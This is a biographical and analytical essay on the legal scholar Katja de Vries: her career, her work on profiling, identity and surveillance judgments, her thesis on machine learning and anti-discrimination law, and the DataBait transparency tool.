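# Katja de Vries: a career from law and philosophy of technology to public law at Uppsala

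## Education and academic posts

Katja de Vries is a legal scholar and philosopher of technology who studies how the law deals with artificial intelligence. She focuses mainly on the difficulty that machine learning causes for privacy, data protection, anti-discrimination and intellectual property law. She is Senior Lecturer in Public Law at Uppsala University in Sweden, where she leads VOICE, a research project on AI-generated voices that runs to the end of 2030. Uppsala University's *Who is speaking* (2026), an invitation to the project's opening conference in April 2026, lists her as Senior Lecturer in Public Law. She studied in three countries and has held research posts in four. Several of those posts were outside law departments, in computer science, business IT and the sociology of law.

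### Studies in Paris, Leiden and Oxford

Before her doctorate, de Vries studied at Sciences Po, the Paris university for political and social sciences. She also took three master's degrees with distinction at Leiden University in the Netherlands, studying civil law, cognitive psychology and philosophy at the same time, and earned a Magister Juris at Oxford, a postgraduate law degree for students trained in a continental legal system. Civil law here means the law between private parties, such as contract and property law, whereas she now teaches public law. Her English staff profile at Uppsala University, *Katja de Vries*, lists these studies but gives no years for the degrees and no degree from Sciences Po.

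De Vries's psychology degree mattered most for her later career. Uppsala University's *Katja de Vries conducts research in legal informatics*, a portrait from the time of her appointment, traces her doctoral thesis to an interest in statistics that she developed while studying psychology. Legal informatics is the study of law and information technology. Statistics is connected to it through machine learning, which means programming a computer to derive a rule or model from examples instead of writing the rule by hand. Machine learning depends on the same kind of inference that psychologists make when they measure a group of people, look for a pattern in the numbers and ask whether it would hold for people outside the group.

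For example, a bank might use a program to find which borrower characteristics went together with failure to repay in the records of thousands of old loans. When the bank runs new applicants through the resulting model, it is profiling them, which means automatically using data to sort people into categories or predict what they will do. If the system then refuses a loan with little or no human involvement, that is automated decision-making. The refusal can raise legal questions that the model's average accuracy doesn't answer, such as why the applicant was refused, whether the bank was entitled to use the data, and whether the model disadvantages people of a certain sex or origin.

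De Vries was a student at the start of the "big data" era, when companies and public bodies were starting to collect enough information to make statistical analysis routine. Few lawyers had much training in the statistics involved.

### Brussels and Nijmegen, 2007–2016

De Vries joined the research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS) at the Dutch-speaking Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) on 1 January 2007, according to *Ekaterina De Vries*, her entry in the Belgian researcher database researchportal.be. In September of that year she also joined the university's Metajuridica department. Her colleagues in Brussels included the legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Serge Gutwirth, and her early research there contributed to FIDIS, an EU project on identity in the information society.

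The database entry and her VUB page list her as Ekaterina. Uppsala uses Katja, except in one staff list that has "Katia". Anyone searching for her early publications should try more than one of these names.

She has remained a member of LSTS, and her Metajuridica affiliation lasted until September 2019 and resumed from April 2020 to March 2022. These affiliations overlap with nearly every post she has held elsewhere. They are best read as a record of her academic ties, since such affiliations need not be paid. Uppsala's account of her career lists no post between the end of 2016 and 2018, but she was still affiliated with Brussels during that time.

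She did much of her research during and just after these years in projects under successive EU research programmes, which tend to put lawyers, engineers and social scientists in the same team. One of these projects, SIAM, aimed to build a decision support tool for buying security technology for public transport sites. An airport or metro operator considering new cameras or scanners could use it to check the purchase against ethical and legal requirements beforehand. Legal advice usually comes later, after the equipment has been installed and someone has complained.

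CANDID, whose full name was "Checking Assumptions and promoting responsibility in smart development projects", covered a broader subject. "Smart" here describes things like homes, meters or city districts that collect data about their users and adjust accordingly, and the project's title suggests some doubt about their developers' assumptions. De Vries was also an active member of Living in Surveillance Societies, a European research network.

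From 2014 to 2016 she worked full time at the Institute for Computing and Information Sciences, a computer science department at Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands. She worked on USEMP, a project that built a tool to show users of social networks what others could infer from their data. She was finishing her doctorate at the same time, and in October 2016 she defended her thesis, *Machine learning/Informational fundamental rights. Makings of sameness and difference*, at the VUB.

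The EU had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on personal data, a few months earlier. It has applied since May 2018. Data can count as personal even without a name attached, if somebody could work out whom they concern. De Vries told Uppsala University that the law addresses a dilemma. Personal data are valuable to the economy and to society, but a society that exploits them freely could turn into a "digital panopticon", with the state and large companies watching everything people do. (The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.) She admitted that complying takes time and energy and that she too finds it frustrating. Many organisations try to escape the regulation by anonymising their data, she said, but it is not always obvious whether they have done so well enough. She was drawn to cases where a law that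 looks simple on paper meets a technology its drafters had not foreseen.

### Copenhagen, Lund and Stockholm, 2018–2020

Three postdoctoral posts followed in quick succession. The first was with the Technologies in Practice research group in the Department of Business IT at the IT University of Copenhagen. In the university's *Katja de Vries*, she describes her field as the challenges that machine learning poses to legal practice when people use it to "profile" others into categories. She was also interested in the professional practices involved in building such systems and in where those practices conflict. Uppsala dates this post to 2018, while Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Ekaterina De Vries* gives 2018–2019.

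The dates of De Vries's time at Lund University, in southern Sweden, are less clear. She went to its Department of Sociology of Law in February 2019 with a project called CRE-AI. The project was about what she calls creative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or sound. The VUB describes it as a two-year postdoctoral project at Lund, from February 2019 to 2021. Lund's research database has the same description, with a start date of 1 February 2019 and no end date. When De Vries thanked her funders in 2020, she dated the Lund grant from 1 February to 1 September 2019. A second grant, from the Swedish Law and Informatics Research Institute at Stockholm University, then supported the same project until 1 June 2020.

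Her own dates are more reliable because they are exact, leave no gap between the two grants, and match Uppsala's list, which has Lund in 2019 and Stockholm in 2019–2020. The two-year description probably reflects the original plan, before she took the project to Stockholm. She kept some ties to Lund. On 27 August 2019, days before the Lund grant ended, she ran a workshop there on "creative machines" with Stefan Larsson and others, and she later joined a project that Larsson leads on automated decision-making in public administration.

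Her teaching up to this point was as varied as her posts. At Saint-Louis University in Brussels, she taught "Law, Ethics and Politics", an advanced bachelor's course for law students. In Copenhagen, she taught "Critical Big Data Management" to master's students at a university devoted to information technology. At Stockholm, she contributed to the law faculty's advanced course in legal informatics, which was the closest of the three to her specialism.

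### Uppsala, from 2020

De Vries moved to Uppsala in 2020, probably around the middle of the year, when the Stockholm grant ran out. The Ragnar Söderberg Foundation, a private Swedish research funder, awarded her research support and an associate senior lectureship in public law for 2020–24. In her project for those years, CreAI, she extended the work on creative AI to EU law.

Uppsala did not state the amount when it announced the award, but the foundation's earlier grants give a rough idea of its scale. In 2018, four awards to the faculty totalled almost SEK 9 million, ranging from just under 1.5 million to about 3.5 million, according to Uppsala University's *Large grant to Faculty of Law from Ragnar Söderberg Foundation* (2018). Those grants went to other researchers for other purposes, so they don't establish how much she received.

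An associate senior lectureship (*biträdande lektor* in Swedish, which Uppsala also translates as assistant professor) is an early-career academic post. According to Uppsala University's *The Faculty of Law's guidelines for the recruitment and promotion of teachers* (2023), the holder does research, teaching and administration, and is supposed to use the time to become an independent researcher and qualify for a senior lectureship. Applicants who finished their doctorate within the previous five years have priority, and de Vries, whose thesis dates from October 2016, was within that limit.

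An associate senior lecturer can apply for promotion to senior lecturer only once, and must do so in writing at least six months before the appointment ends. Experts assess the application, and the university must grant the promotion if they find that the candidate meets the requirements. Besides having good publications, the candidate must have taught, examined and supervised at both bachelor's and master's level, and have completed ten weeks of teacher training or have equivalent knowledge. The university may create an associate senior lecturer post only if it has a documented need and the money for a senior lecturer in the subject.

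De Vries had the higher title by November 2024, when Uppsala University's *Research project on AI-created voices receives millions in funding* (2024) listed her as Senior Lecturer in Public Law. The timing fits a promotion at the end of the four-year term. Her English staff profile still has the old title, and the Swedish version of Uppsala University's *Katja de Vries* has both, with *universitetslektor* (senior lecturer) in the heading and *biträdande lektor* in the text.

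ScholarLink's *Dr. Katja De Vries*, a profile on a commercial site for prospective students, lists her as Associate Professor from January 2024. Uppsala uses "associate professor" to translate *docent*, a Swedish academic title. Uppsala University's *New associate professors at the Department of Law* (2025) explains that the title represents roughly four years of full-time research beyond the doctorate, with publications that considerably broaden and deepen the thesis work. It is a mark of competence rather than a job, and most people who hold it work as senior lecturers.

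De Vries is not among the three new docents in that announcement, nor among the ten in Uppsala University's *Lectures with new associate professors at the Faculty of Law* (2024). The staff list in Uppsala University's *Public Law* gives several of her colleagues the title "Associate Professor and Senior Lecturer" but lists her only as "Senior Lecturer", so that is the title to use. Calling her an associate professor is most likely a translation error by someone who knew only the American career ladder, where an assistant professor who is promoted becomes an associate professor.

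Public law, the other half of her title, is the law of the state and its relation to individuals. In Sweden its core is constitutional and administrative law, and Uppsala University now also includes European law, human rights, medical law, migration law and parts of environmental law. Data protection fits within the subject because it concerns a fundamental right and its rules come largely from the EU. Automated decision-making fits too, at least when a public authority uses it. Someone whose application for a benefit fails because of a computer system needs a reason and a way to appeal, just as someone refused by an official does. Intellectual property, which de Vries also works on, belongs more naturally to the private law she studied at Leiden.

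The post also involves work outside research projects. In 2023 she wrote an opinion on behalf of the law faculty's board about a proposed EU directive on the repair of goods. The Swedish government regularly asks universities and others to comment on proposals before it takes a position. She also contributed to the 2021 volume of *De lege*, the Uppsala law yearbook, on law, AI and digitalisation, which opens with de Vries and Dahlberg's *Preface* (2023). She has kept her older connections throughout her time at Uppsala. A profile by Aalborg University in Denmark, from her CreAI years, lists her as still associated with both the Stockholm institute and the Brussels group where she started in 2007.

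## Profiling and identity: early work in Brussels

When de Vries joined LSTS in 2007, its director was Serge Gutwirth, who had founded the group in November 2003. He taught human rights law and had written his doctorate on the relationship between law and the sciences, according to his staff profile, LSTS's *Serge Gutwirth*. The group replaced an older VUB centre for law and technology and took in some of the university's logicians and philosophers of science. FIDIS's *Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Belgium*, an early description of the group, says it started from the view that the constraints on scientific work should include principles such as accountability, transparency and human rights.

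Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal philosopher, was a senior researcher there. She led the work on profiling within FIDIS and researched the link between profiling, human identity and legal subjectivity (a person's standing as a holder of rights and duties). She ran LSTS jointly with Gloria González Fuster from 2019 to February 2024, according to LSTS's *About us*. De Vries worked with Hildebrandt mostly on the philosophy of profiling, and with Gutwirth on a court judgment about surveillance.

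### Two kinds of identity

In 2008, Hildebrandt, de Vries and Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, edited the FIDIS report *Where Idem-Identity Meets Ipse-Identity*. The two terms in the title come from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who based them on the Latin words for "the same" and "self". A 2009 sequel by the same editors applied the report's concepts to profiling practices.

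Idem-identity is what a person is, meaning the characteristics that make someone the same as yesterday or the same as other people, such as fingerprints, a genetic code, a nationality or a settled character. Ipse-identity is who a person is, as that person experiences it. De Vries (2010) explains in *Identity, profiling algorithms and a world of ambient intelligence* that Ricoeur's model for ipse-identity was the promise. People who make a promise commit themselves to keeping it even if they change in the meantime, so what holds them to it can't be one of the characteristics that make up their idem-identity.

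Suppose a woman buys three books on beekeeping from an online shop. The shop's program compares her purchases with those of other customers, assuming that people who shared tastes in the past will share them in future, and recommends a book on candle-making. The category behind the recommendation concerns her idem-identity, which is her similarity to certain other customers and to herself last month. When she sees the recommendation and wonders whether she really is a beekeeper, or still wants to be one, she is asking about her ipse-identity. More purchase data would not answer that question. FIDIS's *Mobility and Identity*, another report from the network, likewise says that no list of roles or fixed group characteristics can capture ipse-identity.

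Paul De Hert, a law professor at the VUB, wanted to turn the distinction into law. In *A right to identity to face the Internet of Things?*, he drafted a clause under which states would respect everyone's right to preserve and develop both kinds of identity without unlawful interference. The idem half is easier to imagine enforcing in court, since a judge can order a company to correct a file. Nobody can order a correction to someone's sense of self, so the law can at most protect the conditions in which people develop it.

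### How a profile could change a person

De Vries's 2010 article, which builds partly on the FIDIS report, is about "ambient intelligence", a vision of homes, shops and streets full of connected objects that recognise people and anticipate what they want. One of her examples is a coffee machine that identifies its user and signals to the bathroom that this person will want a shower in about 20 minutes. The idea was still mainly at the design stage, but Amazon and the music site Last.fm already used the kind of profiling it would need.

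De Vries starts from Ricoeur's view that people have no immediate intuition of the "I" and can understand themselves only by a long detour through things outside the self. She adds that this detour is technological. She takes the term "apparatus" from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who uses it for anything that can steer what living beings do, think or say, from prisons and schools to pens, mobile phones and language.

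De Vries draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler to connect identity with memory. Animals carry a past in their genes and nervous systems, but humans also keep one in books, tools, recordings and buildings, and so inherit a past that they didn't live through. A woman may feel American because of the songs she sang at primary school, her passport and the television series she watches. De Vries places idem-identity in the feeling that this past is hers, because she inherited it, and ipse-identity in the feeling that it isn't, because most of it happened to other people.

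If people come to know themselves through such things, a profile becomes part of how they see themselves, and they may adjust to it. It doesn't simply record an identity that was already complete. De Vries cites Michael Mozer, who lived with a home system that learned his habits. Mozer began coming home earlier because he felt that the house was "expecting" him by 8 pm. The system's predictions became more accurate partly because he changed his behavior to match them.

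For this reason de Vries judges a profile by whether it is "felicitous", meaning that it works well in its setting, and not only by whether it is accurate. She imagines a billboard at a bus stop that gives two ten-year-olds romantic lighting and shows toy advertisements to an embracing couple. Both guesses are wrong, but if the billboard is meant to entertain, they may do more good than correct ones. But if a bus charges a child the adult fare, people need a way to overrule the system, and the system needs to learn from its mistake.

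One objection is that people can ignore a profile. The woman with the beekeeping books can laugh at the recommendation and close the page. In a footnote, De Vries gives a good answer for people who reject a profile. Someone who insists that he is not a typical Frenchman is still using the category to say who he is. Her answer doesn't cover people who are indifferent to the profile or never see it.

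The premise holds, because language and books count as technology too, and nobody forms a sense of self without them. But it is so broad that no example could count against it, so it can't show that a particular shop's profile has changed a particular customer. That would take evidence that people adopt such categories, and Mozer's story covers only one man, who knew that his house was monitoring him. De Vries leaves this open when she asks whether customers who follow a suggestion have thereby identified with the category behind it.

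A profile can affect the life of someone who ignores it. A bank may refuse a customer a loan because a model has classed her as a bad risk, even if she doesn't know this and her view of herself hasn't changed.

### Three scenarios

De Vries thought that nobody could predict the effects of ambient intelligence without knowing the details of the systems, so she offered three possibilities.

De Vries accepts, up to a point, that a smart trolley that steers people towards their favourite coffee would continue what supermarkets already do. Shelves are arranged for a customer of average height who tends to pick whatever is at eye level, and the layout of the aisles suggests a route. But a trolley can adapt much faster than a shelf and distinguish much more finely between customers.

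In another scenario, people lose sight of the identities that others assign to them. She compares it to the party game in which each player has a name stuck to their forehead that everyone else can read. She gives four reasons why profiling might put people in that position:

- The categories are statistical. An airline passenger whom a system groups with 199 hypothetical terrorists may feel no connection with them at all.
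- People who let devices plan for them may get out of the habit of thinking ahead, and with it of asking what they themselves would want.
- A company keeps a category only while it makes money, which may not be long enough for anyone to identify with it.
- The technology works in the background, so people don't learn why it treated them as it did.

She expects identity to become vaguer in the areas of life that the devices manage, but not to disappear, because people would still form one in their dealings with each other.

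The remaining scenario is the opposite. Constant, visible predictions based on other people's behaviour might make people more aware of how much of their identity comes from outside them. They would experience Ricoeur's and Stiegler's rather counter-intuitive ideas in everyday life and feel what the poet Rimbaud meant by "I is an other".

The last two scenarios depend on whether the design lets people see the profile. People lose sight of a profile when it is hidden and become uneasy when it is shown. Amazon told its customers that it was drawing on the purchases of people like them, whereas an airport system that flags a passenger may give no reason. Both scenarios could easily occur at the same time in different places.

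Which of them happens matters for the last step of her argument, about discrimination. People seldom worry about treatment they haven't noticed, so hidden profiling could cause a lot of unfair treatment with little public debate. She imagines a library that sends readers to different floors according to a score. Readers on the third floor may believe the library understands their tastes, when it has sent them to the outdated books, away from everyone else. Even a reader who suspected this would find a machine harder to argue with than a prejudiced librarian, because institutions tend to assume that machines don't make mistakes.

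De Vries doesn't think better statistics would settle the matter, because even when a difference between two groups is real and statistically significant, "there may be constitutional reasons to ignore" it. She also acknowledges that profiling can help counter an old prejudice, for example when a database shows no difference between the grades of blondes and brunettes.

Her modest claim about awareness is probably right, but seeing one's own profile is often not enough to reveal discrimination. A reader on the third floor would have to know who was on the other floors and why. Finding that out usually takes someone who can compare many cases, such as a regulator, researcher or journalist, who can report discrimination even if no reader has felt anything odd.

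### German judgments on surveillance

De Vries also wrote about state surveillance, working more as a lawyer than as a philosopher. In 2009 she published notes in French and Dutch on a German Federal Constitutional Court judgment about spying software. A journalist and three lawyers had challenged a law on the domestic intelligence service of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state. According to Spoerhase-Eisel's *Online Search and Monitoring of the Internet Unlawful* (2008), the court ruled on 27 February 2008 that the authorities may use such software on a suspect's computer only to protect extremely important public interests. The four-page French note presents the ruling as a limit on online searches through a "renewal" of fundamental rights. The twelve-page Dutch note also covers data mining and remote eavesdropping, according to the publication list of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

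Her publication with Gutwirth is about the same court's next major judgment on surveillance. An EU directive of 2006 required member states to have telecommunications data stored for between six months and two years. On 2 March 2010 the court struck down the German laws implementing it. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's own summary, *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional*, explains that storage on this scale was "not unconstitutional from the outset". The court found the laws disproportionate because they did too little to keep the data secure, limit its uses, inform the people concerned and give them legal protection. Four of the eight judges would have given parliament time to repair the laws while the data stayed in storage.

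De Vries, Bellanova and De Hert published a first analysis of the German Constitutional Court's data retention judgment within three months of the ruling, in *Proportionality overrides Unlimited Surveillance* (2010). Gutwirth joined them as fourth author for the book version, *The German Constitutional Court Judgment on Data Retention* (2011), whose subtitle adds a sceptical "(Doesn't It?)" to the earlier title. The authors criticised the growing tendency to treat proportionality as the "golden criterion" for surveillance.

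Proportionality is a test of whether a measure restricts a right more than its purpose justifies. A court that relies on it can discuss the safeguards around a database while accepting that the database should exist, which is close to what happened in Germany. But on 8 April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice used the test to invalidate the directive itself. *Privacy Is More Than Just a Seven-Letter Word* (2014) describes the decision as setting constitutional limits on mass surveillance.

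### The three robotic dogs

De Vries and Hildebrandt returned to profiling in *Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn* (2013), a book they edited together. The "computational turn" is the spread of data analysis into advertising, government, intelligence work and news. Due process here means the right to contest how profiling systems categorise people and make decisions about them. Some contributors looked for ways to make such challenges possible. Koops wrote about the transparency of decisions, Hildebrandt about building transparency into profiling systems, and Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum about obfuscation, in which people produce misleading data to make themselves harder to profile.

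In the opening chapter, also called *Privacy, due process and the computational turn*, de Vries introduces the subject with a playful parable about three robotic dogs, which raises two problems. The first, which she calls ecology, is how people are to live alongside machines that perceive the world differently from them. The second is how to choose between machines. The pragmatic answer is to choose whichever works best, and de Vries asks for whom it works best and on which task.

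Dogs suit the parable because she distinguishes aids to perception that extend their user from those that act as companions. A pencil or a pair of glasses is an extension. Glasses sharpen what the wearer is already looking at, but they don't pick anything out by themselves. A sniffer dog or a guide dog is a companion that notices things its handler can't, and the handler has to learn when to rely on it.

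De Vries thinks that machine learning algorithms partly extend the familiar ways of reasoning and generalising that people build them on. But the resulting models can also surprise their users and change how those users see things. It is often hard to say how a model arrived at its result, sometimes because a company keeps the algorithm secret but more often, she writes, because the calculations are too long and complex for anyone to follow.

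The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out that when a sniffer dog sits down beside a suitcase, someone can open it to check whether the dog was right. A bank that turns down an applicant because a model predicts she won't repay never finds out whether she would have.

De Vries comes back to the dogs at the end of the chapter and draws four lessons:

1. A machine that gets only general instructions for spotting similarities and patterns, without a definition of each category, gains some autonomy in how it perceives the world.
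2. There are many ways to make a machine learn or generalise, and none of them works in every situation.
3. It is difficult to tell which of a machine's categorisations are correct.
4. Whether a solution is good is a political question and not an objective one.

If a shop uses a program to group similar customers, one method may group them by what they buy and another by when they buy it. Neither is a mistake, because the shop didn't specify what kind of similarity it wanted.

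The fourth lesson is harder to accept as it stands, because many tasks have right answers. A machine that reads postcodes on envelopes either gets them right or doesn't, and the child on the bus has a specific age. If one postcode reader makes fewer errors than another on every kind of handwriting, at the same cost, it is better regardless of anyone's politics.

Such clear cases are less common when machines are used to judge people. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. System A flags 50 claims, 40 of them fraudulent, while System B flags 150, 80 of them fraudulent.

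| | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claimants flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 60 | 10 | 99.3% |
| System B | 80 | 20 | 70 | 99.1% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |

System A is the most accurate, but that hardly settles which one an agency should use. System B catches twice as many frauds but puts seven times as many honest people under suspicion. Choosing between them means deciding how much suspicion of innocent people is acceptable for each fraud caught, and the people wrongly suspected are mostly not the ones who decide. The figures also don't show whether the 70 honest claimants come mainly from one part of the population, or whether the agency should be screening claims this way at all.

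The claim that good solutions are a political matter is too strong for postcodes and about right for benefit claims. De Vries's own questions, "for whom?" and "on which task?", are a better guide because they allow for cases where the answer is the same for everyone.

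## The doctoral thesis: when machines sort people

De Vries's thesis, *Machine learning/Informational fundamental rights. Makings of sameness and difference*, is available only on request, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The best public guide to its argument is a lecture she gave at the IT University of Copenhagen on 26 May 2016, two days after the GDPR entered into force and five months before her defence.

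At that point the thesis had a different subtitle, "Reconciling two Baroque practices of making sameness with a governmentality of proportionality", according to ETHOS Lab's announcement of the lecture, *publicETHOS #8* (2016). "Governmentality" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for the methods by which authorities steer a population. The two practices are presumably machine learning and fundamental rights, the two halves of the main title.

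"Baroque" probably alludes to Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose words open her 2016 slides, *Some legal conundrums in relation to machines that produce differences and similarities*. Leibniz wrote that no two eggs, leaves or blades of grass in a garden are perfectly similar, and that perfect similarity exists only in abstract notions. A program that reads handwriting must ignore many small differences to treat two marks as the number 3. Judges do something comparable when they decide that two people are in the same situation and should get the same treatment.

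### What people put into a model

In the lecture, De Vries argued against two "persistent myths". One is that machines tell cases apart more neutrally, rationally and objectively than people do. The other is that machines are more transparent than people, since nobody can look inside another person's head.

In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples, instructions for finding patterns in them and sometimes feedback on mistakes. De Vries listed six points at which human decisions and errors enter this process. One of her examples of machine learning was sorting job applications, and the case of an imaginary employer illustrates what each decision could involve.

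| Decision | What it could mean for the employer |
|---|---|
| Are the labels on the examples true? | Old appraisals may record whom a manager liked. |
| What counts as the best output? | Rejecting a good applicant may be a smaller or larger mistake than hiring a bad one. |
| How should the outcome be defined? | A "good employee" could be the one who sells most or the one who stays longest. |
| Are the examples representative? | If most past staff were men, the program sees few successful women. |
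| How should newer examples relate to older ones? | The job may have changed since the oldest records. |
| Which type of algorithm should it use? | People can follow a decision tree step by step, but not a large neural network. |

Even if the employer published all six decisions, applicants would not know how the finished model would treat them, because the rule it derives can surprise even the programmer. De Vries's examples included Klarna and Wonga, two companies that decided which online customers could pay later. Their algorithms considered the time of purchase and whether customers had typed or pasted in their name and address. Pasting was more likely to signal fraud, a rule few people would have thought of themselves.

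De Vries is right that a model contains human choices, but it could still be more neutral than a human recruiter. A program can give the same answer to the same application every time. A researcher can also test it on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which would be hard to do with a recruiter. De Vries described machine distinctions as "Not better or worse – just different". That is too general, because some tasks, such as reading postcodes, have right answers.

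Her stronger point, which she had made before, was that accuracy alone doesn't make a machine's distinctions good. People should also ask whether they want to live in the world those distinctions create. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) likewise describes machine learning as a series of design choices with trade-offs. She considers bias a core part of machine learning and not a problem in itself, and she wants the people a system will affect to help design it.

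### Three bodies of law

De Vries compared three bodies of law that might apply when a machine sorts people. Privacy law, in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only if it has a legal basis and the interference is necessary in a democratic society, for example to prevent crime.

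Data protection law also binds companies. Under the GDPR, they may collect personal data only for a specific purpose, and they must use no more than they need and keep the data accurate. The regulation bans using especially sensitive data, such as data revealing ethnic origin, religion or health, unless one of several exceptions applies.

Anti-discrimination law is about how people are treated compared with others. The EU directives that de Vries listed cover racial discrimination in employment, social welfare and access to goods and services, but they cover discrimination based on religion, age, disability or sexual orientation only in employment. They would therefore not stop a shop from refusing credit to people because of their religion, though national law might.

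The directives distinguish two kinds of discrimination:

- **Direct discrimination** means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground, such as race or sex.
- **Indirect discrimination** means using an apparently neutral rule that puts people of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is still lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it.

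In *Test-Achats*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 1 March 2011 against an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported it. Under that exception, a careful young man could pay more for car insurance because other young men have accidents. De Vries concluded from the judgment that "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" do not make a difference in treatment legitimate.

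The ruling helps less when a model doesn't use sex or race. De Vries's first example was a report on software that courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. The American news organisation ProPublica had published the report three days before her lecture, and had found the software biased against black people. The score came from 137 questions, none about race. One was whether a parent had ever been in jail or prison, which can be more common in one group than in another. In Europe, someone challenging such a question would normally claim indirect discrimination, which the other side could try to justify.

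### Same-day delivery by postcode

Another of her examples came from a 2016 Bloomberg investigation, which found that Amazon's same-day delivery served white postcodes better than black ones in some American cities. EU law did not apply there, but in the EU the directive on race would cover such a case, because delivery is a service.

If Amazon chose the postcodes by number of subscribers and distance to the nearest warehouse, the rule would be neutral on its face, because neither criterion mentions race. Choosing areas because of their residents' race would be direct discrimination.

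A court would next look for a particular disadvantage. In a hypothetical city with 100,000 white and 100,000 black residents, same-day delivery reaches 90,000 white residents and 50,000 black residents. The rule leaves out 10% of white residents and 50% of black residents, who are therefore five times as likely to go without the service. That would be strong evidence of a disadvantage, even if nobody at the company intended it.

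Amazon would then have to justify the rule. Delivering quickly at a reasonable cost is a plausible aim, and leaving out a distant suburb with few subscribers could serve it. But if the vans already drove through an excluded district to reach another, excluding that district would save little. The company would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as an earlier ordering deadline or a pick-up point, would not have worked. It might be able to justify excluding the suburb but not the district on the vans' route, even though the same formula had excluded both.

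### Does the law need extending?

In the announcement, de Vries referred to privacy and anti-discrimination law and argued that the existing legal framework "might need to be extended". One reply is that the test for indirect discrimination is already flexible enough. It applies to any "provision, criterion or practice", whether a manager or a model produced it, and a court can weigh the reasons in each case. The postcode example supports this reply because the test needed no special rule about algorithms.

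The reply works only if the people who lose out belong to a protected group. Klarna's customers might be treated worse because they shop at night or paste in their address, and neither habit is a protected ground. A model can create any number of such categories, most of which have no name and no one campaigning for them. Article 14 of the Convention has a more open list, ending in "other status", but it prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. A later protocol has loosened that restriction.

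But a law that protected every category would require a shop to justify every discount. De Vries's cautious "might" seems right. The case for extending the law is strongest for things people can hardly do without, such as credit, housing or work, where someone could lose a great deal because of an odd but harmless habit.

Flexibility also doesn't help people who never learn that a rule exists. De Vries had raised this problem in her 2010 article, and her work on transparency was meant to help with it.

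### DataBait

In Nijmegen, de Vries worked on USEMP, a project that was a response to this imbalance between social networks and their users. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, cites a survey in which 74% of respondents felt they lacked enough control over the data they shared. The project's tool, DataBait, gave users some of the same kind of profiling technology that the networks had. The French research organisation CEA contributed image recognition and text analysis, as it explains in *Social media savvy users are safe users*.

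After a user linked a Facebook account, DataBait analysed the photos, status updates and comments. One function searched the photos for more than 17,000 visual concepts and displayed those it found as a word cloud, with the most frequent largest. Another estimated which cities a user's posts referred to, and used colours to distinguish places the user had stated from those the program had inferred. Clicking on a word or city showed the photos or posts it was based on and the program's degree of confidence, according to *Facebook Users Attitudes towards Secondary Use of Personal Information* (Padyab, Päivärinta and colleagues, 2016).

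The wider design covered eight areas of life, including health, political attitudes, religious beliefs and consumer habits. Popescu, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing transparency and privacy for online social network users*, describe a disclosure score that combined three things: how confident the program was in an inference, how sensitive the user considered it and how many people could see it. A confident guess about a user's religion from a public post would therefore score high, and a doubtful guess about a favourite drink from a private one would score low. The team also proposed a measure of what a post was worth:

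V = I × M

Here, *I* is the user's influence, based on how friends reacted to earlier posts, and *M* is the importance of the new post. The result measures attention rather than money, because one person's data are worth very little on their own.

De Vries was one of the paper's sixteen authors. The paper doesn't list who wrote which part, but she worked on the project as a legal researcher. The legal part covers what social networks should tell people about their profiles and how DataBait itself uses data, since it has to infer users' religion before it can warn them that their photos may reveal it.

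The lawyers' solution to the second problem was a "data licensing agreement". They considered ordinary consent unreliable because users can withdraw it and often have little idea what they are agreeing to. Under the agreement, the user licensed data for a stated purpose, and in return the provider had to show what it could infer from that data. Users also gave explicit consent to the processing of sensitive data. *User Empowerment for Enhanced Online Presence Management* (2015), a conference paper on the project, adds that DataBait could automatically change a user's privacy settings based on what it found.

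De Vries called DataBait's insight "speculative". The tool had access to what users put into Facebook but not to Facebook's own models, so it could show only what current technology might infer. Her slides contrast this with "blackbox testing", in which researchers compare what goes into a system with what comes out. They might set up two profiles that differ in one respect and check whether the profiles get different advertisements. Such a test gives evidence of what a company's system actually does, but it doesn't explain why.

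Padyab and colleagues tested DataBait in six focus groups on a Swedish university campus in 2015. In February and March, 12 people in three groups saw a mock-up of the tool. In August, 15 people in another three groups tried it on their own profiles. Some people took part in both rounds.

Those who saw only the mock-up were often scared or shocked, but they doubted that their own posts would reveal anything unusual, and some saw no need for the tool. People who saw their own results had clearer ideas about how companies or governments could use the data, and several said they would delete pictures. One woman had avoided the Facebook app because she feared it would reveal her location, then discovered that her posts hinted at it anyway. Another preferred summer, but she lived in the north and her photos were full of snow, so a company might have classed her as a lover of winter.

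The study suggests that a person's own data are more persuasive than a general warning. It is weak evidence that DataBait changed what people did, because the groups were small, the participants could influence each other and the researchers recorded intentions instead of later behaviour. The woman with the snowy photos also could not have used DataBait to correct a profile held by an advertiser. In *“What if…?”-explanations* (2021), de Vries wrote that transparency is "an empty shell" when existing power structures prevent people from acting on it.

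### The right to an explanation

The GDPR requires organisations that make automated decisions with serious effects on people to tell them so, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. People also have a right not to be subject to such decisions if they are fully automated, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

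In 2016 it was unclear how much a company had to reveal. De Vries wrote that a company could use a model that people can interpret, build a simpler model that imitates a complicated one's results, or just tell people how its system works. She warned against relying on the last option and pointed to a study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney of discrimination in online advertising. A company can give a fair general description of its system and leave out discrimination like this, perhaps without knowing about it.

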